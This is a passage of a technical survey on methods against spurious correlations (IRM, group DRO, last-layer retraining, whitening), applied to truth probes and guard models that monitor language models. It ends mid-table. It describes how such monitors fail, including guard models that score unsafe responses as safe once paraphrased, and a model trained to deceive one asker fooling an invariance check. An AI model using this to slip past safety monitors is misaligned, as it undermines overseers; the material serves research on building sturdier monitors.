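The gradient is zero if scaling all predictions up or down a little would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the squared gradient relative to accuracy. With squared error, the prediction 0.67·X₂ has a gradient of 0 at e = 1 but −2.67 at e = 2, so the second environment adds a penalty of 7.1λ. The prediction X₁ has a gradient of 0 in both environments.

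### How many environments are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when IRM succeeds at classification. In its model of the data, the label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The intended features are Gaussian and centred on y·μ_c, and both μ_c and the variance are the same in every environment. The spurious features are centred on y·μₑ, and both μₑ and the variance depend on the environment. The classifier receives a function f of all these features, from which they can in principle be recovered. The analysis assumes unlimited examples from each environment.

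Let E be the number of training environments and dₑ the number of spurious dimensions. If f is linear and E > dₑ, then outside degenerate cases every linear representation that meets IRM's constraint uses none of the spurious features. If E ≤ dₑ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation meets the constraint, uses spurious features, and has lower error than the best classifier on the intended features alone. Because IRM minimizes error among representations that meet the constraint, it ranks this one above that classifier.

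Suppose the tone and length of an answer are both spurious features, each with variance 1. For true answers, their means are 1 and 2 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second. Neither feature is stable, but the combination "tone + 2 × length" has a mean of 5 (1 + 4 = 3 + 2) and a variance of 5 in both environments. The best classifier therefore multiplies it by the same number in each, so IRM cannot distinguish it from an intended feature. In a later environment with means of −1 and −2, the combination would have a mean of −5 and point to the wrong answer. A third training environment with means of 2 and 2 would have shown that the combination is unstable, because its mean there is 6, and no other combination of tone and length is stable across all three.

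Each environment after the first removes one such dimension, so dₑ + 1 − E remain with E environments. The remaining combinations can predict the label well. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier built only from spurious features can meet the constraint and outperform one built from the intended features in training, if the stable combination of spurious features predicts the label better than the intended features do.

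The result is worse if f is nonlinear and Φ can be any function. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the intended features when an example's spurious features lie near the centre of a training environment, and uses all the features otherwise, as ERM would. Training examples outside these central regions become extremely rare as dₑ grows. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and regions whose radius is about 22% larger than an example's typical distance from the centre, the theorem bounds their frequency at about 3 in 100 trillion. The predictor therefore looks almost perfectly invariant in training. In a new environment whose centre is far enough away, it behaves like ERM on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations have reversed strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and has a tiny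 penalty, but it doesn't prove that training finds it.

### Invariant predictors that generalize worse

More environments do not always help. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a version of the digits problem with one bit for shape and one for colour. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of examples everywhere. Colour disagrees in 20% of examples in one training environment and 25% in the other, but in 90% of test examples. They compare the original IRM, which allows any classifier w, with "linear IRM", the version that IRMv1 approaches when λ is very large. The losses, in squared error, were:

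| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| **Original IRM** | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **Linear IRM** | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| **Always predicting 0** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM depends on colour more than ERM does. Adding any number of environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time does not change linear IRM's solution. All three trained predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so the errors are in their confidence scores. Those errors still matter when a probe is used as a monitor, because it usually flags a response when the probe's score passes a threshold.

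This happens because linear IRM checks only one average per environment. For squared error, Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, write the condition on a prediction o and label y as E[o·y] = E[o²]. E[o²] can vary between environments, so the relation between prediction and label can vary too, even when every environment meets the condition. They propose requiring E[o·y] to be equal across environments instead. For linear predictors, they prove that this removes all spurious dimensions if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. The threshold is the same as before, but the proof does not need binary labels or Gaussian features.

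Kamath and colleagues also found a problem that remains even when the original objective works exactly as intended. In their example, two features each have a fixed relation to the label, but one of them is usually present in the training environments and mostly absent in some others. IRM picks that feature because it has the lower training loss. When the feature is always absent, its loss rises from below 0.47 to 0.50, the same as always predicting 0, while the rejected feature's loss is 0.47 everywhere. A sign of lying that appears only in long answers would have this weakness if all the training answers were long.

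Finite data adds another difficulty, because random variation in each sample may mean that no useful predictor is exactly invariant. When Kamath and colleagues changed the correlations in three environments by at most half a percentage point, linear IRM went from returning a useful predictor to returning one that always outputs 0.

### Careful tuning and stronger assumptions

Arjovsky and colleagues had tested IRM mainly on small constructed problems. Two of them, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), then ran a much larger comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They tested nine training methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets, each divided into environments. They held out one environment at a time, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ERM did as well as the best of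 the other methods and beat earlier published results on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points.

The choice of settings explained much of this. A researcher has no data from the future environment, so choosing λ means guessing how that environment will differ. Some earlier papers did not explain how their settings were chosen, so the choice may have relied on test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. *ERM++* (2023) later improved the tuning of ERM and reported higher scores than all recent methods on the same benchmark.

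Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset in their benchmark except the coloured digits, the environments changed how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. The benchmark therefore mainly tests variation in style. IRM was designed for correlations whose strength changes, so these comparisons do not show that environment labels are useless.

The penalty can also fail because a model fits its training data too well. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. A model that gets its training loss close to zero by using spurious features therefore incurs almost no penalty. To fix this, they compute the penalty for imaginary environments that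 exaggerate the differences between the real ones. This method did better than other variants of IRM on four image datasets.

Other methods need fewer environments because they assume more about the data. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) match feature distributions across environments in several rounds. Under a variant of the Gaussian model, they prove that their method succeeds with high probability when the number of environments is proportional to the logarithm of the spurious dimension, while ERM and IRM need a number proportional to the dimension. For 4,000 dimensions, the natural logarithm is about 8, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

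The algorithm ISR-Cov, from *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), can work with only two environments. It uses only examples with one label, such as the true statements, and computes a covariance matrix for each environment, which measures how the features vary together. Each matrix is the sum of a part from the intended features, which is the same in both environments, and a part from the spurious features, which differs. Subtracting one matrix from the other cancels the part from the intended features. If the intended feature has variance 1 in both environments and the spurious one has variances 1 and 4, the difference is 0 along the first and 3 along the second. ISR-Cov keeps the directions in which the difference is zero and trains an ordinary classifier on them.

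This works only if the variance changes between environments along every spurious direction and along no intended direction. The proof also assumes unlimited data, since differences estimated from finite data are never exactly zero. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) adds a version that repeats the procedure for many pairs of environments and averages the resulting subspaces.

### A probe trained on a dozen datasets

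Suppose researchers train a truth probe on activations with 4,000 entries, using twelve datasets that each count as an environment. If truth takes up one dimension and any of the other 3,999 could be spurious, Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires 4,000 datasets. Twelve datasets leave 3,999 + 1 − 12 = 3,988 dimensions of spurious combinations that look stable. With twelve, the theorem's guarantee applies only if the spurious features span at most eleven dimensions. Researchers could first compress the activations to twelve dimensions, but they would have to be sure that the compression preserves the truth dimension.

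The theorem's other assumptions fare as follows:

| Assumption | For a probe on twelve datasets |
|---|---|
| **Every example has a known environment** | Holds |
| **The label is equally common in every environment** | Holds after balancing each dataset |
| **The input is a linear mixture of features** | Plausible, since directions often work, but unproven |
| **The intended feature has the same distribution, given the label, everywhere** | Doubtful, since truth probes transfer poorly from plain to negated statements |
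| **Features are Gaussian, with equal variance in each direction** | Fails, though the result of Huh and Baidya does not need it |
| **Environments differ in independent ways** | Often fails, if datasets share templates or sources |
| **Examples are unlimited** | Fails |

The problem in the last row may be the most serious in practice. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can usually separate a few thousand training examples perfectly, whatever features it relies on. Its training loss can then approach zero, and the penalty does too, by the bound of Yoshida and Slavakis. Adding the IRM penalty to such a probe may therefore have almost no effect. The penalty could favour one feature over another only with strong regularization or far more data.

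The nonlinear failure is less of a threat to a linear probe, because a linear probe applies the same rule to every activation. A deeper probe can switch between two rules depending on where an activation lies, and so can a language model during fine-tuning, where the same penalty would act on all of its weights.

A probe can still succeed below the threshold if truth is prominent enough in the activations for even ERM to find it. But with twelve datasets, any success would have to come from that prominence, because the guarantee would not apply.

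### What could count as an environment

An environment is useful if it changes how strongly a spurious feature correlates with the label. Researchers can create this change deliberately, for instance by having 90% of true answers follow the instruction in one dataset and 60% in another. Translating a whole dataset into French does not do this by itself, because it shifts the activations of true and false statements alike, and if true answers were longer in English, they are probably longer in French. Changing the topic but keeping the same template has the same limitation.

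The obvious candidates each cover some spurious features and put others at risk:

- **Topics** can change how plausible or well known the true statements are. For harm they may also change the intended feature, since danger in a chemistry question and danger in a message to a former partner have little in common.
- **Personas** can separate truth from what the model has been told to say. But a persona might also change what the model treats as true, and then the intended feature is no longer stable.
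- **Languages** change vocabulary and grammar, which helps if the correlation between certain words and harm differs between languages. A popular misconception usually survives translation.
- **Paraphrases** keep the meaning and change the wording, so the label should stay the same. They cannot reveal reliance on topic, because every paraphrase of a sentence has the same topic.

A thousand paraphrase styles would still meet the threshold only for the dimensions that wording affects.

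### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested IRM in a setting close to probing. They froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its 768-dimensional sentence embeddings. They compared ERM with IRMv1 on book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), news topics and film genres.

The experiments used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, an inserted marker word matched the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the marker. In the third, nothing was inserted, and texts were selected so that an existing feature correlated with the label. In the test data, the shortcut always pointed the wrong way.

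IRM did better than ERM on this test in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On the book reviews with inserted markers, ERM's accuracy was 11.7% and IRM's was 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM. When the researchers made the shortcut equally strong in both environments, IRM behaved like ERM. IRM's advantage tended to grow as the difference in the shortcut's strength between the environments increased.

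Two environments succeeded in 768 dimensions, which is consistent with the threshold. The researchers introduced one shortcut and varied its strength between the environments, so if the shortcut took up about one dimension, two environments were enough. The test data reversed the shortcut that the environments were built to expose, so the result does not show what happens with spurious features that nobody planned for.

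A less artificial test used online biographies, where gender correlates with profession. Gender matched the stereotype of the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. Mean accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, it rose from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance.

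The final experiment used a shortcut with a meaning of its own. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones:

| | ERM | IRM with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on unmodified reviews** | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| **Accuracy when the actor matches the sentiment** | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| **Accuracy when the actor contradicts it** | 57.4% | 67.1% |

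With λ = 10, the classifier was slightly more accurate over all three kinds of review than with ERM (74.5% against 73.9%), but it remained much more sensitive to the actor than with λ = 100. Choosing λ by accuracy on data like the training data would favour ERM over λ = 100, so the problem Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised applies here too. A researcher needs some examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer to choose the penalty.

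Earlier results on language were weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues report that a 2021 study on judging whether one sentence follows from another found little benefit from treating text genres as environments. The benefit was larger when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. This is a reason to design datasets for honesty probes around suspected spurious features rather than simply collect more topics.

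### Paraphrases and guard models

Guard models classify a language model's responses as safe or unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open-source guard models from three families on responses and their paraphrases. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard model confidently scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses confidently scored as safe had a paraphrase scored as unsafe.

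Their remedy requires no safety labels. For each response, they compute one target score p̂ from the scores of all n paraphrases, then train the guard model to reduce

(1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|.

This loss is stricter than IRM, which allows predictions to change between environments as long as the same classifier stays optimal. It pushes every paraphrase towards the same score, which is reasonable if the paraphrases mean the same thing.

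The choice of target matters because a guard model can be perfectly consistent by giving everything the same score. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean score as the target, verdicts changed less often, but the models moved towards labelling everything safe and lost accuracy. They therefore choose the target based on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, and if a few score much less safe, it is the 75th. For roughly symmetric scores, it is slightly below the middle.

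With this target, the average rate of changed verdicts fell by 45% to 81% in all six models. Accuracy on a separate set of responses with human safety labels rose slightly in five models and was almost unchanged in the sixth. The larger ShieldGemma model changed its verdicts about half as often after training, but it remained a poor classifier, as its accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%.

Results were mixed on styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Verdicts changed less often for confidently unsafe responses in all six models, but more often for confidently safe ones in three. The paraphrases were also imperfect. The same small language model wrote them and judged whether they kept the meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were ones that people had rated very similar, although a strict confidence cut-off raised this above 90%.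 If a paraphrase changes the meaning, training a guard model to ignore the difference would make it less accurate about harm.

### Invariance as a sign of truth

In December 2026, Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, proposed applying the idea to the questions people put to a model instead of to its training. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that the probability a language model gives a statement is a poor guide to its truth. If "The capital of France is Berlin" appeared often enough in the training data, the model would give it a high probability. A person would still reject it, because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers all contradict it. Lopez-Paz suggests judging a statement by whether it holds across contexts, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that objective facts stay the same under all admissible transformations.

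In this procedure, the model receives a question and lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that might change the answer. It then answers once from each perspective, for example as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist looking at the same symptoms. Next, it receives all the answers with the prompt "What is invariant across the following answers?" and reports what they share. If they share nothing, it should decline to answer. An optional further step is to fine-tune the model on the result. Self-consistency, an established method, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote.

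Lopez-Paz accepts that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited, but expects more from language models because a classifier's label carries only a few bits of information, whereas a written answer can include the reasoning behind it. If a model writes that it sees water and therefore guesses "waterbird", the shortcut is visible, provided the model actually used the reasoning it wrote.

Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. The paper calls it a sketch and contains no experiments. Lopez-Paz also points out that one model's answers from different perspectives are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal the effect of a particular framing, but detecting an error that runs through the whole training corpus would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

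Deception is harder to handle than error. In the ally-and-rival game, a model trained to mislead the rival gives opposite answers to the two askers. If the perspectives included both askers, the answers would conflict and the procedure would return no answer, which would at least signal a problem. If every perspective were a rival's, the model would give the same false answer each time, and the procedure would accept it as invariant. The procedure would need at least one context in which the model is honest, and it has no way to identify that context.

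## Balancing groups and retraining only the last layer

IRM needs environments in which the strength of a spurious correlation varies. A researcher who suspects a feature can often label it directly, for instance by noting whether each answer, true or false, follows its instruction. Every training example then belongs to a known group, and training can focus on the group where the classifier does worst.

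### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this by replacing the average loss with the loss of the worst group. With θ for the model's weights and L_g for the mean loss in group g, the objective that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds is to

minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ).

Jumping to whichever group is currently worst makes training unstable. They therefore give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to one, and solve an equivalent problem:

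minimize over θ: max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

The two problems have the same solution because the maximum over q puts all the weight on the worst group. At each step, the algorithm draws an example from some group g, multiplies q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then adjusts θ, by an amount proportional to q_g, to reduce the loss on that example. If four groups start at 0.25 each, η is 0.1 and the example's loss is 2, the weight of its group rises to 0.29. Every training example needs a group label, but the finished model does not need one for new inputs.

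Large networks can defeat the method by fitting every training example, since no group then has any loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this with a much stronger L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. They raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and blond men were rare. Worst-group accuracy on test images was as follows:

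| | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds, usual penalty** | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| **Waterbirds, strong penalty** | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| **CelebA, usual penalty** | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| **CelebA, strong penalty** | 37.8% | 86.7% |

The penalty made ordinary training (ERM) worse, because a model that cannot fit all the data fails on the rare groups first. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty. The model still overfitted small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

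A simpler alternative is *reweighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number that is larger for smaller groups. After tuning, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the shortcut. Reweighting reached 64.8% on this task, below both ERM at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%.

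For a linear probe, the two methods are more similar than one would expect from these numbers. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex and the model's parameters are bounded, the group DRO solution also minimizes some weighted average of the group losses. A linear probe's logistic loss is convex, so group DRO on a probe amounts to reweighting the groups with weights that the algorithm finds.

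### Refitting the last layer

*Deep feature reweighting*, the method that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, needs group labels only for a small part of the data:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Make a group-balanced set from held-out data, by keeping the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
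4. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen network's features on this set. Repeat with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

Because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features, Kirichenko and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. They tune only the penalty's strength. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. In the last one, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

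| | ERM | Group DRO | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| **CelebA** | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| **MultiNLI** | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| **CivilComments** | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

ERM's score on Waterbirds varies between papers because their training settings differ. Refitting lowered average accuracy by 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI.

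Retraining only the last layer works because ERM learns the intended feature even when the network's answers hardly depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background were completely correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

A harder test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature. The bottom half held the intended feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves agreed in every training image, the networks relied on the top half alone and scored 0% on the worst group. But a logistic regression fitted to their frozen features on group-balanced images classified the bottom half accurately for digits and clothes. It failed for cars and trucks, which are much harder to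 tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the halves agreed in 99% of training images, it succeeded for all three pairs. A network's score on the rare groups therefore does not reliably show what its features contain.

### Where the improvement comes from

Group DRO trains the whole network, so its success might come from learning better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by refitting the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before refitting, and 91.1% and 90.0% after. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer. Most of group DRO's benefit therefore comes from better weighting of features that ERM also learns.

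Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that refitting the last layer on held-out data does not improve on ERM if the groups have the same proportions there as in the training set. Some earlier experiments had suggested that it does, which would make group labels unnecessary, but the methods that seemed to work without those labels were balancing the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have a low p, so the rare groups gain weight, but so would mislabelled examples.

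### A linear probe is a retrained last layer

Retraining the last layer is the same operation as training a linear probe, so it carries over to probing more directly than any other method for spurious correlations. Researchers can refit a probe in minutes and need no access to the model's training. The ally-and-rival game already included an example of this method, a probe that recovered the secret bit after training on both kinds of round.

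Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had been trained on the task itself, whereas nobody trains a language model to label its own lies. Izmailov and colleagues tested a closer case. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and refitted its last layer without training the rest on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, against 92.9% when they also trained the rest. A larger network reached 94.0% without that extra training and 94.3% with it. They warn that these figures overstate the benefit of pretraining, because the larger network's pretraining labels included many of the same bird species. On their other datasets, training on the task improved every model's features. A language model's pretraining text contains many true and false statements but no labels for whether this model believes what it is writing, so honesty may be more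 like those other datasets than like Waterbirds.

The other difference is the supply of balanced data. One suspected spurious feature gives four groups, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number, so ten features give 2,048 groups, most of which would be empty in any real dataset. Public data for training guard models can lack a group even when there is only one suspected feature. Balancing also works only for features that someone has labeled.

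### What the frozen features must contain

Refitting can only use what the network already computes. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse when ERM learns the intended feature well enough. In their model, the label is the intended feature plus noise of variance c, and the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance s. In the test data, the spurious feature is noise alone. The lowest training loss comes from mixing the two, with a share

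α = s / (c + s)

for the intended feature and 1 − α for the spurious one. Suppose a network has room for only this one mixture, and the intended feature has variance 10. Refitting can then rescale the mixture but not separate its parts:

| | c = 1, s = 4 | c = 4, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the intended feature** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Lowest possible squared error in the test data** | 1.0 | 4.0 |
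| **Squared error after refitting** | 1.2 | 10.2 |

In the second column, recovering the intended feature means scaling up a mixture that is mostly the spurious feature, which also scales up the noise. The general theorems cover two-layer linear networks with unlimited data. If the intended feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after long training is at most 1 + c/s times the lowest possible. If it is noisier, the error can stay far higher. In experiments on images, Ye and colleagues found that when the intended feature was the noisier one, training on the task made the features worse for refitting the last layer than the pretrained ones. Waterbirds is an easy case by this measure because the bird determines the label exactly, while the background mismatches the label 5% of the time.

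Labels for honesty are probably noisier than that. People might be wrong in 15% of cases when they label a model's answers as lies, while an evasive tone agrees with their labels in 95%. Fine-tuning on those labels would then shift the model's features towards tone. A probe doesn't change the features, so it avoids this particular harm, but it depends on the model having learned to represent honesty separately from tone during pretraining.

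Real networks sometimes fail to separate features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert's *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions for the balanced set and the test set.

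| | ERM | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Malignant, no patch** | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| **Malignant, pasted patch** | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| **Benign, no patch** | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| **Benign, patch** | 100.0% | 95.8% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they mean the group that was worst under ERM. After refitting, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so the lowest accuracy rose only to 77.7%. The classifier is also still more accurate on images with a patch, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones, which would give the classifier a new shortcut. Forcing a language model to give the opposite of its usual answer could produce examples with the same defect.

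Maps of which image regions activated each neuron suggested another cause. Refitting had set 96% of the weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to patches. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear layer can subtract a spurious signal that is added to the intended one, but it cannot undo this kind of switch. The evidence comes from a handful of neurons, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. By contrast, *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) found that in small networks trained on artificial data, separate neurons learned the two features, and refitting mainly reduced the weights on the spurious ones. The spurious feature stayed in the representation even after the network had fully learned the intended one, so a later refit on unbalanced data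 could make the network rely on it again.

### Why group weights can have no effect

Balancing the groups by discarding examples removes most of the data, while reweighting keeps all of it. In the table of 1,000 birds, giving each of the 50 exceptions a weight of 19 makes every group count equally. However, these weights may have no effect on a probe with more dimensions than training examples.

Such a probe can usually classify every training example correctly, which makes the data *separable*. Let m be an example's margin, the probe's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so that m is positive if the answer is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), or about e^(−m) for large m. Once every margin is positive, doubling the probe's weights doubles all the margins and reduces the loss, so without a penalty the weights grow forever. An example with weight 19 contributes

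19 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.94)),

so the extra weight has the same effect as reducing its margin by 2.94. That matters when margins are around 3. When they have grown to 300, it is a change of 1%, and in the limit it disappears.

What remains is the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the w that minimizes ‖w‖² subject to

yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

The group weights do not appear in this problem. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to show that reweighted and ordinary logistic regression converge to the same classifier on separable data.

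They also explain why that classifier tends to rely on the spurious feature. With many noisy dimensions, a probe can memorize an example by adding a little of that example's own noise to w, which hardly affects its other predictions. Each memorized example makes w longer, and the maximum-margin solution keeps w short, so it tends to memorize few examples. A probe that uses the background has to memorize only the 50 exceptions, whereas one that uses a noisy intended feature might have to memorize 200 of the 1,000 examples because they fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Under the conditions of their theorem, the worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise dimensions, but below one quarter for a reweighted classifier without noise dimensions. These conditions are extreme, since the common groups must make up at least 99.95% of the data.

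An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, on less extreme data, resembled probing. They passed Waterbirds images through a frozen network, expanded its features into up to 10,000 random combinations, and fitted a reweighted logistic regression without a penalty. With 90 combinations, the worst-group error was 26.6%. With enough combinations to fit every training image, the worst-group error was at least 42.4%, although the average error had fallen.

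Deep networks behave similarly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training but had no clear relation to them after 1,000 passes through the data. For linear models, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that the weights affect how fast training converges on separable data.

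In practice, a probe may never get near the maximum-margin solution. Hill and colleagues measured how quickly last-layer retraining approaches it and found the convergence extremely slow. Group weights can therefore still affect an unpenalized probe, but how much depends on when training stops, which few papers are likely to report.

### Penalties, subsampling and whitening

An L2 penalty stops the model's weights from growing without limit, so the margins stay small enough for group weights to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that the penalty restored part of the group weights' effect in their networks, while dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not. They object that the size of this effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that researchers have no way to know which strength gives the intended balance.

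The penalty also has a bias of its own, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive. Let λₖ be the variance of the activations along their k-th principal direction, and vₖ the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance one. The L2 penalty is then proportional to

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

A direction with variance 25 needs only one fifth of the weight that a direction with variance 1 needs to have the same effect on the output, so it adds one twenty-fifth as much to an L2 penalty. The maximum-margin solution minimizes the same sum of squared weights, so it also favours high-variance directions. If tone varies more than truth in the activations, both methods favour tone.

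Whitening removes the preference without group labels by rescaling the activations to variance one in every direction before fitting the probe. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the intended one. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and still did much better than ERM when there were more. It also improved accuracy on standard benchmarks, and researchers can combine it with group-balanced refitting. When examples are few, estimates of the small variances are unreliable and dividing by them inflates noise, so Holstege and colleagues correct the estimates first. Whitening also assumes that the spurious feature is more prominent than the intended one. The transfer of truth probes between some datasets suggests that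 truth is sometimes more prominent, in which case whitening removes a preference that helps the probe.

Subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, works on separable data because it changes the constraints on the classifier. With only 25 examples left in each group of birds, a network that uses the background must memorize half of the data. On CelebA, a large network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the images, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and almost the same average error. Deep feature reweighting also balances the data by subsampling, so it avoids the failure of group weights.

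When examples outnumber dimensions, keeping all the data can be better. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study two classes of unequal size, with Gaussian features and squared error. Let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The two classes have equal error if each rare example has the weight

(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ).

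The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual choice of weight. For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2 it is 4, but the whole formula gives 7. With a weight of 7, reweighting had a lower error than subsampling, which discards data and so raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5. If δ is 2π or more, no finite weight makes the errors equal. For a probe with 4,000 dimensions and a class that makes up 5% of the data, equal errors therefore require more than 40,000 examples. Probe datasets are usually far smaller, so subsampling or a penalty is the safer choice.

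### A handful of positive examples

Subsampling is hard to justify when the smallest group has three members. Monitoring data may be similarly unbalanced, with thousands of records of normal behaviour and very few confirmed lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on a few positive examples and an equal number of negatives, then compared them with probes trained on the same positives and all available negatives.

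One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives. The honesty data came from MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. The linear probes had an L2 penalty and weighted the classes equally. The table gives the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives caught at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

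| | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Spam, 1 to 10 positives** | +0.045 | +0.093 |
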